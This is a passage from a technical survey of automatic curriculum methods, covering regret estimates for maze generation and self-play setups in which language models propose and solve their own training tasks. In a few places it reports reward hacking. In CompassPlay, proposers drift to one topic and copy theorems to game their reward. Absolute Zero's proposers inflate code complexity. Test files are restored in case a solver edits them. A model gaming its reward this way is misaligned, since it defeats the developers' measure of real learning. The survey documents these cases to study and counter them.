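A measured change is noisy because it combines the errors of two measurements. With eight rollouts before training and eight after, and a solve rate near 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.25, much larger than the real gain of 0.1 in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200 rollouts before and 200 after. A teacher that also favours falling performance, as the one by Matiisen and colleagues did, has to use the absolute value of the change. For the coin toss, the measured absolute change will average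 about 0.2, even though nothing has changed. Averaging over a longer period reduces the noise but makes the score slower to respond when the agent improves.

In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticized an earlier score, marginal benefit, which compares an agent's returns on a task before and after an update. They objected that it is noisy and computationally demanding, and estimated that each score typically requires 1,000 to 10,000 steps of additional rollouts.

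Value predictions provide a cheaper measure of progress. Tzannetos and colleagues tested a method that favours tasks whose predicted return has recently risen:

| Selection method | Steering through a gap, average reward | BasicKarel, average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in predicted return | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Learnability from predicted return | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Uniform sampling | 0.36 | 0.64 |

On BasicKarel, this version of learning progress did worse than choosing puzzles at random. A better measure of progress might still work, since the value function's prediction may rise without any change in what the agent can do. Learning progress should also have its clearest advantage when some tasks are coin tosses, but neither task set included any.

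### Failures after a promising start

Other researchers have tried to improve the regret estimate itself. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, introduced a score called maximised negative advantage (MNA). MNA is high when the agent reaches a promising position and then does badly, unlike positive value loss, which is high when the agent does better than it predicted.

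The reasoning starts from a lower bound on regret. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has reached some state could reach it again and then carry on as usual. The best achievable return is therefore at least the reward earned on the way to that state plus the value of the state. Taking the highest such total along a rollout gives

regret ≥ maxₖ [ reward earned before step k + V(sₖ) ] − V(s₀)

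when V gives the true values and there is no discounting. In practice, the agent only has estimates of V, so MNA replaces V(s₀) with what happened later in the rollout, repeats the calculation from every step over different lengths, and averages the results.

In the earlier example, a student predicts returns of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 during a rollout and then fails. The positive value loss is 0. With a lookahead to the end of the rollout, the MNA score is 0.6, because the highest prediction from each step onwards is 0.6 and the final return is 0. If the student had succeeded and earned 0.8, the MNA score would be 0. The value function may be too optimistic about impossible tasks, so MNA sets the score to 0 for any task the student has never solved.

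The researchers tested the score on ordinary mazes, on mazes where the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto marked squares. In most random mazes with a key and a door, the agent can walk around the door, so mazes that require the key are rare. These are the average solve rates on test tasks over eight runs:

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
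|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |

MNA made the most difference in the key mazes. SFL solved 68% of those, possibly because learnability counts only the final outcome. In Sokoban, however, SFL solved only 2%, and ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. A single unreachable box makes a Sokoban puzzle impossible, so most random puzzles can't be solved, and many of the rest are hard. The researchers suggest that this makes a score designed to find hard tasks less useful there, which is plausible but untested.

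### Building a maze as the agent explores

The same work used MNA to train a teacher that builds tasks. Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) builds the maze during the rollout, whereas PAIRED's adversary gets a single reward for a finished maze. The agent sees a five-by-five square of cells in front of it. Whenever unfilled cells come into view, the teacher fills them with walls, empty floor, the goal, the key or the door before the agent moves again.

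Because MNA is an average over the steps of a rollout, the teacher can receive it in parts. After each placement, the teacher receives as its reward the share of the score from the agent's steps before the next placement. The teacher also never spends effort on parts of the maze that the agent doesn't visit.

DEGen solved 96% of the ordinary test mazes and 93% of the key mazes. A teacher that used the same score but built the whole maze in advance reached only 34% and 8%. DEGen's advantage over replay grew with the size of the training mazes. With 17-by-17 training grids, DEGen solved 78% of the key mazes and PLR with MNA solved 77%. With 21-by-21 grids, PLR fell to 43% and ACCEL to 31%, while DEGen solved 80%. A random generator produces useful key mazes less often as the grid grows, so replay has fewer of them to choose from.

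The choice of score was essential here too. When the teacher trained on positive value loss or MaxMC, the agents did no better than those trained with domain randomisation, and usually worse. A DEGen run took about 26 hours, compared with 7 for PLR and 6 for ACCEL, and the comparisons gave each method the same number of agent updates rather than the same computing time. DEGen also requires knowing which parameters determine what the agent is about to see, which is easy in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game or with a real robot.

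### How far a task moves the weights

Yuan and colleagues took a different approach with PACE, short for Parameter Change Environment Design. It scores a task by how much a training update on that task would change the policy's weights. The argument uses a first-order approximation. If J(θ) is the expected return on the task with weights θ, a small change Δθ improves it by about

ΔJ ≈ ∇J(θ) · Δθ

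A plain gradient step with learning rate α sets Δθ = α∇J(θ), so ∇J(θ) = Δθ/α. Substituting this gives

ΔJ ≈ ‖Δθ‖² / α

The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the squared length of the change in the weights, so a task that moves the weights twice as far as another gets four times the score. PACE makes a trial update on the task, measures the change and discards the new weights. It then stores and replays the highest-scoring tasks, as PLR does. The score requires one extra update but no extra rollouts.

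After 30,000 updates on mazes, PACE's agents solved 83% of 12 hand-designed test mazes on average, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for ACCEL and 60% for domain randomisation. In Craftax, a survival game with long sequences of goals, PACE's agents earned an average reward of 31.2, compared with 27.7 for domain randomisation and 25.4 for PLR.

These gains may be somewhat too high, because Yuan and colleagues chose their settings using the same 12 mazes and 20 Craftax worlds on which they reported results. The paper is also inconsistent about Craftax. After removing the top and bottom quarters of the results, PACE averages 0.694 in the paper's text, with robust PLR second, but 0.750 in the full table, with domain randomisation second. The rewards on individual worlds fit the table better. PACE ranks first either way, but the experiments did not compare it with SFL or MNA.

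The derivation also assumes that the update follows the true gradient. In practice, a gradient estimated from a few rollouts is noisy, and the noise raises the score because the score squares the gradient's length. An update can move the weights a long way because the agent was lucky, without improving the policy. Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation for the score, not as an exact account of training, which uses PPO and takes several steps on each batch.

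### Costs and blind spots

Two extreme tasks show how the scores differ. One is solvable, but the agent has never solved it and correctly predicts that it will fail. The other is a coin toss that pays 1 or 0, for which the agent correctly predicts 0.5. Applying the formulas without discounting gives these average scores:

| Score | What it needs besides an ordinary rollout | Solvable but never solved | Coin toss |
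|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | The best achievable return | 1 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | Nothing | 0 | 0.25 |
| MaxMC | A record of the best return so far | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learnability | Many more rollouts | 0 | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | Many rollouts before and after training | 0 | 0, with a lot of noise |
| MNA | A record of whether the agent has ever succeeded | 0 | 0.25 |
| PACE | A trial update | About 0 | Above 0 |

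Learning progress is the only practical score that scores the coin toss correctly on average, but measuring it well takes the most computation. That advantage matters less in deterministic tasks, where learnability is a reasonable choice if simulation takes little computation and success is easy to define. MNA and PACE need less computation per task. MNA has the stronger results where hard tasks are rare, but it failed in Sokoban, so adopting it without testing is risky.

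Every practical score is about zero both for a solvable task that the agent has never solved and for an impossible one. A teacher using any of these scores therefore can't single out a maze with a locked door until the agent has opened such a door at least once. The agent has to reach that first success by chance or by practising easier tasks, such as a maze where the key lies right beside the door.

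## How do language models set training tasks for themselves?

A language model can write its own training tasks as text or code. It can usually solve some of them from the start because it has learned from a large amount of human writing. Checking the tasks is harder, because a made-up maths question may have no answer or several, and it comes without a verified solution.

Most systems divide the work between a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Often one model takes both roles under different instructions, and reinforcement learning trains it in both.

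### One program, three tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, left the checking to a Python interpreter. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of these pieces gives a task:

- Deduction: predict the output from the program and the input.
- Abduction: find an input that makes the program return a given output.
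- Induction: write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs.

One example is a program that sorts a list of n numbers, multiplies the smallest by n, the next by n − 1 and so on, and adds the results. For [1, 2, 2, 3] it returns 4 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 17. The proposer's prompt for a new program contains six earlier tasks from its own store and an instruction to produce something different. The store started with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

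The interpreter then runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes or returns nothing. A filter rejects programs that use banned modules, such as those for random numbers or the system clock. Finally, the interpreter runs the program again and rejects it if the output has changed. Every program that passes all three checks enters the store.

A deduction task based on this program could hide the 17. An abduction task could require an input for which the program returns 20. The proposer's own input may have been [1, 2, 3, 4], but [20] is equally correct, because the interpreter runs the program on the solver's input and checks whether the output is 20.

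In the published example, the program became an induction task. The solver saw five pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that would also work on hidden pairs. It made several arithmetic mistakes and concluded that two of the given outputs, 17 and 5, should have been 13 and 0. Its final program was correct anyway, and running the code checks only the answer, so it doesn't detect mistakes in the reasoning.

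### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each task eight times to estimate the task's solve rate. The proposer receives a reward of 0 if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and otherwise 1 minus the solve rate. For example, if the solver writes a correct program in two of the eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75. The proposer receives −1 for a task that fails the validity gate.

Unlike learnability, p(1−p), this reward keeps rising as tasks get harder, until the solver stops succeeding at all. But eight attempts often miss a rare success. For a task with a true solve rate of p, the expected reward is

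(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which peaks at about 0.65 when p is 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way, without any problems written by people. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and maths benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size trained by reinforcement learning on human-collected problems. The model's maths average rose by 15.2 points, although all its training tasks were about code.

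However, that comparison mixes different starting models. When both started from the ordinary version of the same 7-billion-parameter model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8 with tasks it wrote itself, slightly below the 48.6 that Open-Reasoner-Zero reached with 57,000 human-collected problems.

Most of the gain also came without training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, still on tasks that the current model wrote, the average score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about four-fifths of the full system's gain. The average was lower when they removed earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt (43.8) or used only deduction tasks (43.3). In this system, variety of tasks seems to have mattered more than fine control of difficulty. A small independent replication, *Reproducing Absolute Zero*, found that accuracy on held-out problems rose by about 10 percentage points over 200 epochs,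 while the proposer's reward stayed low until step 180.

### Eight answers to the same problem

Many of these systems train the solver with GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem. The update makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

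Suppose the solver answers a problem eight times, and each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong answer 0:

| Correct answers | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards produce no gradient, as with mazes that an agent always or never solves. (The standard deviation is then 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from a reference model can still change the weights, but it gives no information about how to solve the problem.

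Intermediate difficulty helps in two ways. First, a group of eight answers is more likely to contain both correct and wrong ones. The chance is 99% at a solve rate of 0.5, 57% at 0.1 and 15% at 0.02. Second, the advantages in a mixed group are larger in total when about half the answers are correct. Their absolute values add up to 8 when four answers are correct and to 5.3 when only one is. This sum is proportional to the square root of learnability.

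Partial credit can make some groups of failed attempts useful for training. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) describes a system called LURE, which rewards the solver for progress that a program can verify, so two failed attempts can still receive different rewards.

Absolute Zero avoids an update of exactly zero in another way. It trains on one answer per task and compares the reward with the average for all tasks of the same kind in the batch. A wrong answer to an impossible task therefore still changes the weights, but the change only makes that answer less likely, out of a practically unlimited number of wrong answers.

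### Majority votes instead of a checker

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to maths questions without a program that could check the answers. Two copies of one model act as proposer and solver and train in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The share of answers that agree with the label, written p̂, stands in for the solve rate. The proposer earns

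1 − 2·|p̂ − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. It then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten answers agree.

Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times, 15 three times and 9 once. The label is the most common answer, 12, and p̂, the share of answers that match it, is 0.6. The proposer's reward is 0.8 before any penalty, and the question is used for training. If the correct answer is 15, training rewards the solver for answering 12, and nothing in the loop can detect the error.

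The filter removes some of these cases, because very low agreement often means that the question is unclear or the label unreliable. When Huang and colleagues turned the filter off, the average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter can't remove them all, since a solver can make the same mistake six times. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round and that this share then fell.

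Even so, training on these labels improved the models, at least at first:

| Maths average | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| R-Zero with an untrained proposer | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Training the proposer added 4.9 points for the smaller model but only 1.6 for the larger one. Most of the improvement came early. The project page for *R-Zero* lists maths scores of 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 for the smaller model after one, two and three rounds, and the scores eventually fell with further training.

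Although R-Zero's labels are noisy, it outperforms Absolute Zero in these results. This is probably in part because R-Zero trains directly on maths, whereas Absolute Zero's gains have to transfer from code.

### Breaking software and repairing it

Real software provides plenty of material for tasks and a way to check solutions. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a single model insert bugs into existing code and repair them. Each environment contains a software project and everything needed to run it, but the model has to work out how to run the project's tests.

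To make a bug, the model deletes code or reverses an old change from the project's history, then makes any edits needed to keep the project running. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug. For example, it might delete the lines of a calendar program that handle leap years, along with the test for 29 February. The solver receives the broken program and the deleted test, but no written description of the bug, and has to make the test pass again.

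The validity gate runs the tests in several versions of the project. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough must fail once the bug is added, and some of the failures must disappear when the weakened tests replace the originals. Another check restores the changed files one at a time. Each restoration must make at least one failing test pass, which rules out edits unrelated to the bug. Before training begins on a bug, the system deletes the project's history so that the solver can't look up the original code. It also restores the original test files before grading, in case the solver has edited them.

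The model earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid one that the solver always or never repairs. Otherwise it earns 1 − 1.8s, where s is the solve rate. For valid bugs, this is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it ranks them in the same order. The relative penalty for an invalid bug does change, and such a bug now scores only slightly worse than a valid one that the solver always or never repairs.

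If the solver's failed repair breaks the program in a new way, that version also becomes training material, with a second bug on top of the first. These "higher-order" bugs are more like the mistakes programmers make while editing than large deletions are.

Wei and colleagues started from a version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real programming problems. The self-play model stayed ahead of a baseline trained with the same environments and settings, but on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. It improved even though the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and it had never seen such descriptions in training.

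How the proposer created bugs also mattered. When simply told to insert a bug, the model drifted towards trivial one-line changes that taught the solver little. Generating new bugs throughout training worked better than training on bugs from earlier self-play, which suggests that adapting the bugs as the solver improves helps somewhat.

### Predicting difficulty without running the solver

A single attempt to repair a bug can take tens of minutes, and estimating the solve rate of each proposed task takes several attempts. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROPEL, a method that replaces most of these attempts with a prediction. First, an untrained proposer writes a large set of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times. A small classifier, called a probe, then learns to predict whether a task falls in the desired range of difficulty.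 Its inputs are activations from a frozen copy of the proposer, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes the task.

During training, the proposer receives the probe's score as its reward for each valid task and a fixed penalty for each invalid one. Scoring takes one pass through the frozen copy of the network, and the solver doesn't have to attempt the task. Because the copy is frozen, the proposer can raise its reward only by writing different tasks, not by changing the activations that the probe reads for a given task.

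For code and maths, the desired range was one to three successes in eight attempts. For software bugs, where attempts take much longer, it was one or two in three. The bug probe was trained on 1,757 examples, only 362 of which were in the range. At 20 minutes an attempt, labelling all the examples would take about 1,750 hours of solver time, but this would only need to be done once.

Wolf and colleagues then tested the trained proposers with real attempts by the solver:

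| Tasks | Solver | In the desired range before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code induction | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 10.1% | 20.0% |
| Code induction | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 5.3% | 12.6% |
| Bugs in unfamiliar projects | Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 9.8% | 19.6% |

The share about doubled in each case, though the result for bugs comes from a single training run. In maths, questions were kept only if two other models agreed on the answer, and the share among those kept rose by 17 percentage points for the smaller solver and 11 for the larger. All these figures describe the supply of tasks and don't show how much a solver would gain from training on them. The probe predicts difficulty for the solver that supplied its labels, so as that solver improves, the predictions will become out of date, like the old scores in a replay buffer.

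A proposer trained against a fixed probe can also exploit the probe's errors. Wolf and colleagues found that their proposer drifted towards a single topic. They reduced this problem by using several probes and basing the reward on only the lowest of their scores. This still raised the share of useful tasks by 86% over the untrained proposer.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

Two tasks with the same solve rate can teach different things. If a solver gets both a date-formatting puzzle and a counting problem right one time in four, Absolute Zero would give the proposer a reward of 0.75 for each, even though only the counting problem may help with the maths the developers care about.

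The reward in *CompassPlay* (2026) depends on whether learning from a task would also help with a set of reference problems. Let g be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the proposed task, and g_ref the gradient of its average loss on the reference solutions. A small training step of size η on the task changes the weights by −ηg, which lowers the reference loss by approximately

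η · (g · g_ref)

The dot product g · g_ref can be large because the gradients point in similar directions or just because g is long. CompassPlay therefore divides it by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. With a reference gradient of (1, 0), for instance, a task with gradient (2, 2) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 0.71, while a task with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1. The cosine favours the second task because its gradient points in the same direction as the reference.

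The main experiment kept Absolute Zero's code tasks and changed only the proposer's reward. The references were 32 maths problems with solutions, which neither the proposer nor the solver saw as tasks. After 200 training steps on a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the average scores were:

| Training method | Three coding benchmarks | Five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
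| Solver training only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Cosine reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

In maths, the difficulty reward did no better than leaving the proposer untrained, which fits the small effect Zhao and colleagues had found. The cosine reward did better in both subjects. Its 1.5-point lead over the difficulty reward in coding looks more reliable than its 2.7-point lead in maths, where results varied by about 3 points between its three runs. It also had information from the 32 worked solutions, which the other methods lacked.

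An earlier method, SOAR, measures usefulness more directly by training a copy of the solver on a group of tasks and checking how much better it does on the references. In a reimplementation, each SOAR step needed 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. A full 200-step run with the cosine reward took 95 GPU-hours and ended with higher accuracy.

Removing the gradient's length improved the results. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine averaged 58.3% in coding and 48.1% in maths, compared with 56.0% and 45.2% for the plain dot product, in one run each. PACE does use length, scoring a task by the squared length of the change it makes to the weights, regardless of direction. But PACE chooses among existing mazes, while a proposer can learn to write tasks that produce long gradients for no useful reason.

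The proposer can exploit the cosine reward too. In a second experiment, it wrote theorems for Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It started from a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof supplied the reference gradient. The easiest way to match the gradient was to repeat the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Copying was suppressed once the reward was multiplied by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original. The solver then proved as many of 3,323 target theorems as it did with a difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

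PROPEL reduces the number of attempts the solver has to make, but it treats every task in the right range of difficulty as equally useful. CompassPlay distinguishes between those tasks, but it still needs the solver to attempt each one several times because it rewards only tasks that the solver sometimes gets right.

### Difficulty measured by structure

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn practical planning problems into equations. For example, a bakery might earn 3 per tray of bread and 2 per tray of cake, with room for four trays and enough flour for only two trays of bread. The best plan is two trays of each, for a profit of 10. A proposer writes the problem as a story, along with the equations and code, and an optimisation program such as Gurobi finds the best value. A solver is given only the story. If it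 overlooks the flour limit, it gets 12 instead of 10 and fails.

The proposer's reward is the product of three factors. The first is 0 unless the equations have a best solution that the optimisation program can find. The second is lower if the proposer's own code gives a different value from the program's. The third measures structure, including how many variables and constraints contribute to the problem and how closely the constraints are connected. Adding a duplicate constraint doesn't raise this third factor.

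The solver then attempts the new problems, which measures their difficulty. The system uses the structure of the medium-difficulty ones to update the third factor, and this sets the target for the next round. As the solver improves, problems with more structure become medium-difficulty, and the target shifts toward them. This reward produced better results than either a reward based directly on solve rates or a simple pass-or-fail reward. The solver's failed attempts earn a little partial credit depending on how far they got, so that GRPO has different rewards to compare.

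Matching the best value doesn't prove that the solver's equations describe the whole problem. If the bakery had flour for five trays of bread, equations that left out the flour limit would give the same best value, and the check would accept them.

### Giving the proposer something to work from

Wei and colleagues argued that a loop without outside material can't teach a model facts that neither the model nor the environment contains. Someone alone with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language but not what programmers have built with it. Wei and colleagues used software projects as the outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes SPICE, which uses documents instead. Its proposer retrieves a passage and writes a question whose answer comes from the text, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. The paper's own system, R-Few,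 gives the proposer a few human-written problems as examples and mixes human problems into the solver's training.

The solver's past mistakes can guide the proposer too. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, observed that ungrounded questions may get longer without getting more useful, for instance by adding to the story but not to the mathematics. Their system, DiagEvo, uses another language model to compare a failed attempt with one that reached the majority answer, and stores the cause of the error. The proposer then writes new questions aimed at the errors that recur most. DiagEvo also drops questions where the two most common answers have similar numbers of votes. Because it relies on majority votes, it may treat a correct answer as a mistake.

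The averages over nine maths and general reasoning benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | R-Few | DiagEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 41.8 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 50.2 | 49.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 50.0 | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion parameters | 24.7 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 38.4 | – | 41.9 |

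Documents helped most when the starting model was weak and made almost no difference for the stronger Qwen3 model. The figures for Absolute Zero, SPICE and R-Few come from an earlier paper, so small differences may be due to the test conditions. DiagEvo had the advantage of a second model that was already instruction-trained, but it used no human-written problems or documents.

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the proposer a library of skills. Each skill contains instructions, hints and examples for one kind of task, along with programs that check whether a proposed task is valid. The proposer draws a skill and writes a task of that kind. It also writes some tasks without a skill, to find kinds that the library lacks. After each round, the system revises skills that led to invalid tasks, removes obsolete ones and turns promising new tasks into skills.

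Without skills, the proposer failed to produce valid logic puzzles in self-play. With them, training raised scores by up to 12.0 points on logic puzzles and up to 42.9 points on using software tools. These are the largest gains among several models, and typical gains were smaller.

The validity gate in Skill Self-Play also requires the solver's most common answer to match the proposer's. This removes many tasks with a wrong reference answer, but also some good ones. If three of ten attempts are correct and the other seven all give different answers, the task passes. If four of those seven give the same wrong answer, the task fails, so the gate removes the tasks on which the solver repeats a mistake most consistently.

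## How is a changing set of training tasks measured?

A teacher may produce thousands of tasks in one run, far too many for anyone to read, so researchers summarise them with numbers. Reports that a curriculum is growing more complex or staying diverse often mix up four properties:

- Difficulty is how often the current agent fails the tasks. It changes when the agent does, even if the tasks stay the same.
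- Structural complexity is a feature of the task alone, such as the number of walls in a maze.
- Diversity is how much the tasks in a set differ from one another.
- Novelty is how much they differ from the tasks used earlier.

Two small sets of mazes on a grid of 169 squares show how much these can differ. Set A holds four long, winding corridors with no junctions. The agent has never seen such a corridor, but it can follow walls, so it nearly always reaches the goal. Set B holds four small mazes with several forks each. The agent has trained on all of them but has not mastered them.

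| | Set A: winding corridors | Set B: small mazes with forks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (average solve rate) | 95% | 40% |
| Complexity (average shortest route) | 60 steps | 12 steps |
| Diversity (squares that differ between two mazes in the set) | 4 | 50 |
| Novelty (squares that differ from the closest earlier maze) | 45 | 0 |

Set A is more complex and more novel, and set B is harder and more diverse. If a teacher switched from B to A, a chart of route lengths would show rapid progress, even though the agent would have almost nothing left to learn from A.

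### Solve rates

The share of tasks in a useful range is more informative than the average solve rate, because the average can rise while that share falls, as in the maze batches described earlier.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, measured this share in their own runs of R-Zero, counting a question as useful if between 30% and 70% of the solver's answers agreed. By the fifth round, only 11.8% of the questions from a 4-billion-parameter proposer met this condition, and 6.4% of those from an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the change came early. Between the first and second rounds, average agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the larger, so most questions had become too easy. (The paper plots this number as "mean difficulty", although a higher value means an easier question.)

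A steady solve rate can also hide real change, because the tasks may get harder as fast as the agent improves. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, separated the two effects in a modified version of R-Zero. They saved 200 questions from each of five rounds, had GPT-4o supply the answers, and tested every version of the solver on every set:

| Questions from | Untrained solver | Solver the proposer was targeting | Final solver |
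|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 2 | 44.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Round 4 | 40.0% | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Round 5 | 39.0% | 47.0% | 50.5% |

The figures in the middle column barely change. In the outer columns, where the solver is held fixed, the later questions are harder. With 200 questions per set, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the untrained solver's drop from 47.5% to 39% is suggestive but not conclusive. An average near 50% doesn't show that individual questions had solve rates near 0.5.

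### Walls, routes and lines of code

Measuring a task's structure requires no agent and almost no computation. Dennis and colleagues tracked the number of blocks in PAIRED's mazes, the distance from start to goal, and the length of the shortest route. They also recorded the shortest-route length of mazes that the agent had solved, which avoids crediting a teacher for long mazes that no agent can solve. However, in this experiment they used that length to evaluate the methods after choosing each method's settings to maximise it.

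The shortest-route count can also mislead, because a maze with no route counts as zero. If half the mazes in a batch have no route and the rest have 20-step routes, the average is 10, the same as for a batch in which every maze has a 10-step route.

A maze with more walls or a longer route is not necessarily harder. Agents trained with domain randomisation did well on random mazes with 50 blocks but failed every attempt at the human-designed Labyrinth. Difficulty depends largely on the decisions along the route. In a 60-step corridor without forks, the agent only has to keep going, but on a 12-step route with four two-way forks, where a wrong turn ends the attempt, guessing succeeds once in 16 attempts on average. Length matters more when time is short or the agent has to remember where it has been.

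For Absolute Zero's programs, Zhao and colleagues logged two measures of complexity. One, from a package called ComplexiPy, estimates how hard code is for a person to follow. The other, the Halstead metric, is based on counts of operators and the values they act on. They also logged two measures of diversity:

- The edit distance between the syntax tree of a new program and those of the reference programs in the prompt. A syntax tree represents the structure of the code, so renaming a variable changes it less than adding a loop.
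- Answer diversity, 1 − p(answer), where p(answer) is the share of all past answers that were the same. If 30 of 100 past tasks had the answer 0, another task with that answer scores 0.7.

All four rose during training, although none was part of the reward. However, the prompt told the proposer to write programs that differed from the examples and required many steps of reasoning, which weakens the evidence that the variety arose spontaneously.

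Some of the added complexity may also have had little to do with the task. When Zhao and colleagues compared programs that computed the same function, the proposer's version on average scored 0.27 higher on ComplexiPy than the solver's. Induction tasks hide the program, so convoluted code doesn't affect the solver.

One of the paper's examples is a long program that supposedly rebuilds a matrix from a jumbled list, and whose comments describe zigzag and hill-climbing patterns. The solver has to find a list that produces a given output. But the code uses only the list's length, so any list of 20 items is correct.

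### PATA-EC on two terrains

Enhanced POET's terrain has no fixed list of parameters to compare, so Wang and colleagues measured novelty with PATA-EC (Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization). Under this measure, a course is new if the agents that do well on it differ from those that do well on other courses.

Take five agents, flat ground and a course with stumps. Agent E walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. PATA-EC works as follows:

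1. Test every agent on both courses, including agents in the archive.
2. Clip the scores to a fixed range, here 50 to 300. Differences between two clear failures, or between two agents that have mastered the course, then disappear.
3. Rank the agents on each course from worst to best, and rescale the ranks to run from −0.5 to 0.5. In this example, tied agents share the average of their ranks.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists.

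| Agent | Flat: score | Flat: clipped | Flat: rescaled rank | Stumps: score | Stumps: clipped | Stumps: rescaled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 330 | 300 | 0.375 | 20 | 50 | −0.375 |
| B | 310 | 300 | 0.375 | −40 | 50 | −0.375 |
| C | 250 | 250 | 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| D | 180 | 180 | −0.25 | 150 | 150 | 0.25 |
| E | 120 | 120 | −0.5 | 240 | 240 | 0.5 |

distance = √(0.75² + 0.75² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.54

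The largest possible distance with five agents is 1.58, so these courses are almost opposites under PATA-EC. Suppose a third course has slightly rough ground, and every agent scores 60 points lower on it than on flat ground. Apart from the tie between A and B, the agents stay in the same order, and the distance from flat ground is only 0.18. PATA-EC therefore largely separates novelty from difficulty.

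The measure also depends on differences between the agents. If all five walked in nearly the same way, much of the ranking would be due to luck, and two similar courses could appear far apart. A new kind of obstacle that hindered every agent equally would hardly change the ranking.

Wang and colleagues compared PATA-EC with the hand-made measure on the original courses, where both work. POET produced the same diversity and levels of challenge with either measure, but it needed about 82% more training steps with PATA-EC. The extra training seems reasonable, since PATA-EC also works when nobody can list the relevant features. Testing archived agents on every new course may add more computation, because the 82% figure is for training steps.

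### Coverage of states and actions

PATA-EC suits a population of agents, but PLR and ACCEL train only one agent. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) introduced *CENIE* (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment), which measures novelty from the situations that one student encounters and what it does in them.

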